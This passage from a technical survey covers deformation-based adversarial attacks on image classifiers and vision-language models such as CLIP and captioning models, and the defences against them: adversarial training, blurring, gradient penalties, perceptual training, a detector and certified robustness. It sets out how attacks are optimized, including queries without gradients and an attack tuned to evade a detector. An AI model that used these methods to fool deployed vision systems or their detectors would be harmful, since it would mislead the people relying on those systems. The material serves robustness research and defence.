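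A mixture of perspective warps with different numbers of free parameters did even better, at 54.3% on ConViT. When the noise was computed this way on ResNet-50, GPT-4o failed to name the main object in 58 of 100 pictures. The test has no failure count for the unaltered pictures, and the grader might also have rejected GPT-4o's descriptions of some of those.

An attacker could apply the idea to displacement fields by optimizing a field that still fools the surrogate after random rotations, changes of scale or further warps. It also suits diffusion attacks, where elastic deformation between denoising steps could keep the attack from relying on details that affect only the surrogate. This deformation would leave some trace in the final image, unlike DeCoWA's.

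### Deforming the image by querying the target

An attacker who can send images to the target and see its scores does not need a surrogate. *STBA* (2024) deforms images with a displacement field and estimates the gradient from the target's outputs.

An attacker usually estimates the gradient by trying random deformations. Suppose that adding 0.01 times a random field z to the current displacement field raises a wrong class's score by 0.004 relative to the correct class's, and that subtracting the same amount lowers it by 0.002. The slope in the direction of z is then about 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.3, so the attacker adds 0.3z to a running estimate and repeats this with another random field. The average over many fields points roughly along the gradient. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 displacement components, so a few random fields give only a crude estimate.

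*STBA* displaces only the high-frequency part of the image, which holds edges and fine texture. Displacement hardly changes flat areas anyway, but restricting it to this part also changes its effect on edges. For example, slightly blurring a row with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives a low-frequency part of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 and leaves a high-frequency part of 0, 0, −0.25, 0.25, 0, 0. If every pixel takes its high-frequency value from its right-hand neighbour and the attacker then adds the two parts together, the row becomes 0, −0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1. An ordinary displacement would move the edge by one pixel and keep it sharp. Here the edge stays roughly in place but becomes softer, and one value falls below the valid range, which cannot happen with ordinary bilinear interpolation.

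#### Wrinkles that mislead vision-language models

A query attack becomes easier with fewer numbers to choose. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, deform photographs as if someone had printed them on creased paper or cloth. They describe the surface by a height field z, the sum of ripples that spread from randomly placed centres and fade with distance. There are large, medium and small ripples, each with its own strength, frequency and rate of fading. The displacement is proportional to the slope of the surface:

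τ(u) = γ · ∇z(u)

The reading points on both sides of a crest move towards it, so the wrinkle enlarges the image there and squeezes it in the troughs.

A genetic algorithm chooses the settings. It keeps a population of eight candidates, scores the picture each one produces, and forms new candidates by combining and randomly altering the best. Until a picture fools the model, its score rises with lower confidence in the correct class and, with less weight, with similarity to the original. After that, the score depends only on similarity. The search evaluates up to 350 pictures per photograph and uses no gradients, but it needs the model's probability for the correct class.

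Hu and colleagues attacked four versions of CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written class names. They used 300 photographs in 30 categories. The table also gives the results of ITA, an earlier attack that changes only the lighting.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | After the wrinkle attack | After ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 43% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 58% | 64% |
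| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 66% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 42% | 51% |

The wrinkles lowered the models' accuracy by 32 to 54 percentage points, but they are easy to notice. GPT-4o gave the original photographs an average naturalness score of 3.65 and the wrinkled ones 2.29 to 2.72. Images from the lighting attack scored lower still, at 2.11 to 2.17. These scores are only a rough guide, since GPT-4o was a poor substitute for human raters in the SCOOTER study. In one of the paper's own tests, giving more weight to similarity with the original lowered the naturalness score and made the attack succeed more often, though that weight should have the opposite effects.

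#### How far the wrinkled pictures transfer

Hu and colleagues then tested the wrinkled photographs on models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 graded the results. Caption scores fell by 17 to 40 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 23 to 31 points. OpenFlamingo's caption score fell the most, from 70.20 to 30.18. The paper gives this drop as 50.02 instead of 40.02. One model described a parked car in a picture of a fighter jet, and another described two apples in a picture of a bedroom.

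The captioning results show transfer to a new task more than to an unknown model. The captioning models contain an image encoder of a type the search had attacked, either OpenAI's CLIP or EVA-CLIP, and the language model works from that encoder's output. If the encoder misidentifies a jet, the caption is likely to be wrong too. Hu and colleagues conclude from the losses on all four CLIP models that the weakness is transferable, but they ran a separate search for each model. Showing images optimized for one CLIP model to the other three would test the claim.

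#### Wrinkles or shadows

The attack also changes the brightness by multiplying each pixel by a factor that rises with the height of the surface. The factor is between 0.4 and 0.8 in the troughs and 0.2 to 0.4 higher on the crests. At the lowest settings, a grey level of 200 becomes 80 in the troughs and 120 on the crests. Hu and colleagues call this variation "mild" and treat the deformation as the main cause of the errors.

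The wrinkle attack experiments cannot separate the effect of displacement from that of brightness, because every ripple changes both. The researchers tested each ripple size alone, the large and medium ripples together, and all three sizes together, which worked best or nearly best. ITA, which changes only the lighting, came within 9 points of the wrinkle attack on three of the four models, though the gap was 18 points on EVA-CLIP. Running the search once with displacement alone and once with brightness alone would separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't report displacement in pixels, so readers cannot compare the size of the wrinkles with ADef's 3-pixel limit.

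The paper also reports losses of 23 to 45 points in a second set of results, which it labels "random" without defining the word. If "random" means wrinkles with randomly drawn settings, more than 70% of the damage on each model required no search. An attacker could make such images without a surrogate or queries, and could use them on a model that gives no feedback.

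## Training, detection and proof against deformations

Two early tests gave different results on whether training a classifier against noise also protects it from deformations. Both used adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. They usually make these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes pixel values in many small steps and pulls back any change that exceeds a fixed limit. Against networks trained this way, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, but ADef succeeded on only 7% and 20%.

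### Noise training under two attacks

Xiao and colleagues trained networks against noise of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and up to 8 grey levels per pixel on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates of stAdv and of two noise attacks with the same limits as the training noise.

| PGD-trained network | Fast gradient sign method | Carlini and Wagner's noise attack | stAdv |
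|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Alaifari and colleagues used PGD with the same limit of 0.3 on two MNIST networks, and trained two more copies on ADef's deformations. Their ADef success rates count only digits the network labelled correctly before the attack.

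| Network | Trained on | Success of PGD noise | Success of ADef |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD noise | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| MNIST-A | ADef | 100% | 54.2% |
| MNIST-B | PGD noise | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| MNIST-B | ADef | 100% | 45.1% |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two attacks are compared on the same network design. MNIST-B has the same layers as model C, and on that design the attacks succeeded on 20.4% and 28.1% of digits. Unlike MNIST-B, MNIST-A has max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each block of four positions. Pooling may absorb some small movements, but MNIST-A and MNIST-B also differ in other ways.

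The remaining 8-point gap could come from ADef's 3-pixel limit, which stAdv does not have, or from differences in how the two attacks search. Using a fixed target class should have lowered stAdv's success rate.

It is also unclear which networks stAdv attacked. Xiao and colleagues describe a white-box test, but also write that they tested the defences on examples "generated against" their models, which could mean the undefended versions. The noise results suggest that it does. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 grey levels, and it mislabelled 13.2% of unaltered images and 51.0% under a strong noise attack. The 13.9% that Xiao and colleagues report for a noise attack on the wide ResNet is close to such a network's error rate without any attack. If their images came from undefended networks, the 28% to 50% measures transfer, and stAdv might succeed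 more often when run directly on the defended networks.

### How much movement a noise limit covers

A small enough deformation changes pixel values only slightly, so it also counts as small noise. At the sharpest edge, from black to white, moving the point where the image is sampled by d pixels changes the value by at most √2·d − d²/2, and diagonal movements change it the most. The change stays below 0.3 when d is below about 0.23 pixels. A network that resists all noise of up to 0.3 therefore also resists every deformation of an MNIST digit with a maximum displacement below about 0.23 pixels.

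By the same calculation, the CIFAR-10 limit of 8 grey levels covers a movement of only about 0.02 pixels. Softer edges allow more movement, but noise training should still protect photographs much less than digits. Consistent with this, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 was only 4.8% accurate under the bounded version of stAdv that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

Xia and Li found much better protection on CIFAR-10. Their noise-trained networks kept about 60% accuracy under 20 gradient steps on the displacement field, while ordinary networks kept 7% to 11%. They limited the field to 0.01 without giving a unit. If their coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, this limit is about 0.16 pixels, so the deformations were probably smaller than those in the other test.

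Training on ADef's deformations was less effective than training on PGD noise, even against ADef. One likely reason is that ADef stops at the decision boundary, where the correct class has almost the same score as the wrong one. Such an image produces only a moderate loss, so training on it moves the boundary only a little. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, which gives the network harder examples.

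PGD noise succeeds against the ADef-trained networks 100% of the time. Small deformations can't add a pattern to the blank background of a digit, so these networks never learned to ignore such patterns.

Alaifari and colleagues caution that the comparison needs repeating on ImageNet before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

### Blurring the image first

Xiao and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no retraining. It replaces every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before the image reaches the classifier. Since stAdv's deformations often depend on details smaller than a pixel, averaging can remove part of their effect.

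After blurring, the three MNIST networks correctly labelled 59.0%, 64.2% and 79.7% of stAdv's images, and the two CIFAR-10 networks 45.1% and 50.1%. Xiao and colleagues report that the same blur restores accuracy to around 70% on images from the fast gradient sign method and around 80% on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They conclude that stAdv's images are more robust to blurring, although on MNIST model C blurring worked about as well as it did against the noise-based attacks.

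The defence failed once the attacker knew about it. Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the network as an extra first layer and ran stAdv on the combined network, and the success rate returned to nearly 100%. Averaging is linear, so the gradient passes through it and the optimizer finds a field that still works after blurring. The earlier accuracies therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the blur.

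### Penalizing the displacement gradient

Xia and Li reduce a network's sensitivity to movement without making adversarial examples. They add a penalty to the training loss L:

L + μ · Σ ‖∂L/∂τ(u)‖₂²

The derivatives are taken at zero displacement, and the weight μ is separate from stAdv's λ. To first order, a small field can raise the loss by at most the length of this gradient times the length of the field, with both lengths taken over all pixels together. Suppose only two pixels have nonzero derivative vectors, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). The gradient then has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so a field of length 0.2 can raise the loss by at most 0.1, or by at most 0.05 if the gradient is halved.

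An older method penalizes the gradient with respect to pixel values instead, which also makes the network less sensitive in flat areas, where a small deformation cannot change anything. The new penalty ignores those areas and acts mainly on edges.

The table gives the accuracy of a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. Images that the network mislabelled before the attack count as errors. Xia and Li chose the settings so that the defended networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images. The stAdv version uses plain gradient descent instead of L-BFGS, and the last attack listed searches without gradients.

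| Training | Unaltered images | 20 gradient steps | stAdv version | Gradient-free search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| PGD noise | 80.8% | 60.1% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Pixel-gradient penalty | 82.9% | 49.8% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| Deformations | 82.8% | 66.3% | 48.6% | 57.7% |
| Displacement-gradient penalty | 82.5% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Deformations and displacement-gradient penalty | 82.7% | 68.1% | 74.6% | 61.7% |

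Deformation training did best against gradient steps, which had produced its training examples, while the new penalty did better against the stAdv version. Xia and Li suggest that deformation training partly overfits to the attack used in training. Combining the two methods gave the best results in every column but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 7 points.

The accuracy figures for the stAdv version are probably too high. The gradient-free search used the same weight to balance success against deformation, yet it fooled even the ordinary network more often. A well-tuned attack with gradients should do at least as well as one without them. The lowest accuracy in each row is a safer estimate, which gives 57.1% for the new penalty, 48.6% for deformation training and 61.7% for the combination. Even these figures may be too high, because different attacks can fool the network on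 different images.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a single defence against noise, deformation and changes of colour. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains on the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, LPIPS being the distance that compares a neural network's internal activations for two images. In symbols, it minimizes the average over the training images of

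max L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where y is the correct label and d is the LPIPS distance. The training attack maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty for any distance beyond ε. One variant measures the distance with the network in training ("self") and the other with a fixed AlexNet.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) can protect against deformations without using a displacement field, because it trains on images within a set LPIPS distance of the original. A slightly deformed image is close to the original in LPIPS even if its pixel values differ greatly. An ℓ∞ limit wide enough to include the same images would also allow very strong noise.

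The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, again counting images mislabelled before the attack as errors.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, stAdv | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise | ImageNet subset, unaltered | ImageNet subset, stAdv | ImageNet subset, ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 86.8% | 4.8% | 49.0% | 81.7% | 4.6% | 55.7% |
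| ℓ2 noise | 85.0% | 7.8% | 39.5% | 75.3% | 22.8% | 46.1% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 2.6% |
| PAT, self | 82.4% | 46.4% | 30.2% | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 64.5% | 28.7% | 75.7% | 39.0% | 46.8% |

Training on stAdv left the networks with almost no protection against noise, as training on ADef had done on MNIST. PAT gave substantial protection against both stAdv and noise without using either attack in training. On CIFAR-10, PAT's AlexNet variant resisted stAdv better than the network trained on stAdv did, but it mislabelled 28.4% of unaltered images. On the ImageNet subset, training on stAdv was the best defence against it.

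An attacker can also choose whichever attack works on a given image. With four attacks to choose from on CIFAR-10, the best PAT network kept 27.8% accuracy, and the best network trained on noise alone kept 4.6%. With five attacks on the ImageNet subset, the figures were 32.5% and 12.3%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training on all the attacks together. On CIFAR-10, training on the attack with the highest loss for each image gave 40.0% accuracy against stAdv and 21.4% when the attacker could choose among the attacks. This took about four times as long as PAT. Picking one attack at random for each training step was faster but gave only 1.2% accuracy against stAdv.

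Networks trained with PAT are still vulnerable to some images within PAT's own perceptual limit. A stronger perceptual attack, developed by Laidlaw and colleagues alongside the defence, reduced accuracy to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. PAT's results against stAdv therefore depend on the attacker using stAdv rather than searching all images within that limit.

Protection was also uneven in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which trained models on elastic deformations and on other attacks, then tested each model under many conditions. Without regularization, the model trained on elastic deformations scored from 0.01% to 94.06%. The highest regularization setting raised the worst score to 2.76% but lowered the best to 76.85%.

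### Detecting a deformed image

A detector tries to flag altered images and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents one for models like CLIP, which label an image by comparing it with written class names. The detector compares the image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that changes the image's similarity to the class names is likely to change its similarity to these prompts too.

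The detector summarizes the 70 similarities in 43 numbers. Some describe the average and spread within each group of prompts. Others measure whether prompts with related meanings have similar values, how far the similarities differ from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into one suspicion score. In a test with PGD noise, adding the numbers that measure change under these slight transformations improved detection more than adding any other group.

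Like stAdv, Flow, one of the five attacks, uses a displacement field, bilinear interpolation and a smoothness term. It also limits the field to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the dataset, but the unit is not stated. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for one CLIP-style model, ViT-B/16. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

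| Test with the Flow attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on Flow | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Detector trained only on PGD noise | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| Attack optimized against the detector | 76.9% | 84.1% |

The second row is encouraging because the detector recognised deformed images after training only on noisy ones. The third row is closer to what a defender should expect from an informed attacker. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 76.9% would catch only about 27% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

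In the same test, the best of four detectors based on distances between image embeddings reached 65.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on STL-10, so the new detector still did better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that the attack optimizes against each detector separately, but they don't give its loss or number of steps, or report how many of the images that evaded detection still fooled the classifier. A stronger attack could lower the figures further. But if some images evaded the detector only because they no longer fooled the classifier, the figures would make the detector look worse than it is.

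### Proving that no small deformation works

A certificate is a proof that no deformation within a given limit changes the label. Ruoss and colleagues published the first certificates for general displacement fields. They start by computing the lowest and highest values each pixel can take if its reading point may move by up to δ pixels horizontally and vertically. Within a cell of the pixel grid, the interpolated value is linear along any horizontal or vertical line, so the extremes lie at the corners of the area the reading point can reach in that cell.

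For greyscale images, these ranges are exact. If every pixel can move independently, each combination of values within the ranges can be produced by some displacement field. Proving robustness to such fields therefore means proving robustness to noise with a separate limit for each pixel. The limit is zero in flat areas and large at edges.

#### The two-pixel example

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the rest of the method on a toy network with two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the neighbouring values allow x₀ to range from 0 to 0.25 and x₁ from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

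a = max(0, 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₀ + 0.125)

The correct class gets the score b − a and the wrong class gets −2a. For the undeformed image, a is 0 and b is 0.625, so the correct class scores higher, 0.625 to 0.

The simplest way to check the deformed images is to pass the ranges through the network one step at a time. This gives 0 to 0.5 for a and 0.125 to 0.875 for b. The correct score lies between −0.375 and 0.875, and the wrong score between −1 and 0. These two ranges overlap, so the proof fails. But the overlap is misleading because the comparison allows a to be 0.5 in one score and 0 in the other.

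Subtracting the scores before inserting the ranges avoids this problem. The lead of the correct class is (b − a) + 2a = a + b, which is at least b, and b is at least x₁ − x₀ + 0.125. Even with the lowest x₁ and the highest x₀, the lead is at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125, so no allowed deformation changes the label.

If the constant in b is −0.125 instead, the same argument gives only −0.125 and fails. In the new worst case, the first pixel takes its value from half a pixel to its right, and the second pixel from half a pixel to its left. A flow constraint of γ = 0.25 rules this out because it lets neighbouring displacements differ by at most a quarter of a pixel.

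To use the constraint, the verifier must relate pixel values to displacements. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. Ruoss and colleagues bound the pixel values with the planes x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w. The lead is then at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v. This bound is lowest at w = −0.5, where the flow constraint allows v to be at most −0.25. The lead is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.0625, and the proof succeeds. For a full image, a linear program finds this minimum over all pixels together.

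#### From 6% to 77%

Ruoss and colleagues ran two verifiers on 100 images per dataset. The first, DeepPoly, is fast and keeps one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron. The second uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents the network exactly, but it was limited to five minutes per image. The table gives the share of digits that each verifier certified at δ = 0.4 for a small MNIST network.

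| Flow constraint γ | DeepPoly | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 99% |

The rise from 6% to 77% mostly reflects the looseness of DeepPoly's bounds. Even without a smoothness constraint, the MILP verifier proved that the network resisted every deformation field within the limit on at least 89% of the digits. The network was also unusual because Ruoss and colleagues had trained it on deformation attacks of up to half a pixel.

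At γ = 0.001, the fields are almost uniform shifts, varying by at most 0.027 pixels along a row. Ruoss and colleagues also exclude fields that sample outside the image, so a pixel on the left border cannot take its value from further left, or one on the right border from further right. Taken literally, the two rules together limit every horizontal and vertical displacement to 0.027 pixels, far below the stated 0.4. If the verifier applied only the flow constraint, the 77% figure covers nearly uniform shifts of up to 0.4 pixels in each direction.

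Certified rates fall quickly as the allowed displacement grows. For a small MNIST network trained with a method that makes proofs easier, the MILP verifier, with no smoothness constraint, certified 95% of digits at a maximum displacement of 0.3 pixels, 74% at 0.5, 33% at 0.7 and 13% at 0.9. ADef's successful deformations of digits on undefended networks averaged more than 1 pixel.

The CIFAR-10 rates also need to be adjusted for the networks' low accuracy. At δ = 0.4, the MILP verifier's certified rate for one network rose from 38% without a flow constraint to 69% at γ = 0.001, but that network labels only 42.6% of test images correctly. The 69% must therefore either be a share of the correctly labelled images or count every image whose label stays the same, right or wrong. In the first case, about 29% of all images would be both correctly labelled and certified. A larger ResNet had a certified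 rate of 89% at γ = 0.1 but an accuracy of only 27.7%, and the verifier took an average of 19 minutes per image. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to certify ImageNet networks because the available ones were either not provably robust or too inaccurate.

### A guarantee from random deformations

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) obtains certificates for larger networks by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version. The smoothed classifier deforms the image many times with random displacement fields, runs the network on each deformed copy and averages the class probabilities. A small additional displacement changes this average only gradually, even where the network's own output changes abruptly.

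Suppose the random displacements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. Let p_A be the average probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every displacement field whose length is at most

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 pixel, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 1.28 pixels. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it gives 2.33.

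Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so Alfarra and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 random deformations per image. They use a lower bound for p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, unlike that of Ruoss and colleagues. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still fail on a deformation inside the radius.

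#### What a radius of 2 covers

On general displacement fields, the smoothed classifiers correctly labelled and certified about 90% of MNIST digits and 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius limits the combined length of all the displacement vectors, √(Σ ‖τ(u)‖₂²), so it is not necessarily more generous than the 0.4 pixels of Ruoss and colleagues. One pixel can take its value from 2 pixels away only if every other pixel stays in place. If all 784 pixels of a digit move equally far, each can move only 2/28, or about 0.07 pixels.

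A uniform shift of a digit by 2 pixels has a combined length of 2 × 28 = 56, which is 28 times the radius. Alfarra and colleagues make the same point, but their printed formula gives about 40. More samples would help little. Even if all 100,000 deformed versions received the same label, the radius could not exceed about 3.8σ. At the largest σ they tried, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, this limit is about 27 pixels for a digit, less than half the 56 needed to cover the shift.

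Irregular deformations can also easily exceed the radius. If an attacker moves 100 pixels along a pen stroke by half a pixel each, the Euclidean norm of the displacements is 5. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates for general fields cover only imperceptible deformations.

#### Fewer parameters, larger movements

The guarantee covers much larger deformations when the random deformations have only a few parameters. For shifts, the smoothed classifier averages over two random numbers instead of 1,568, and the radius limits the length of the shift. Alfarra and colleagues certified 99.2% of MNIST digits and 88.8% of CIFAR-10 images against all shifts of up to 5 pixels. For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, they certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images.

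These certificates do not cover the irregular fields that ADef and stAdv produce. Alfarra and colleagues studied an intermediate case, smooth fields built from eight low-frequency wave coefficients. They certified about 90% of digits and 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2, but this radius measures the coefficients and does not convert simply into pixels.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also applies the random changes in a smaller space. It certifies geometric robustness by adding Gaussian noise to an image generator's internal representation, so its guarantee covers only deformations the generator can produce.
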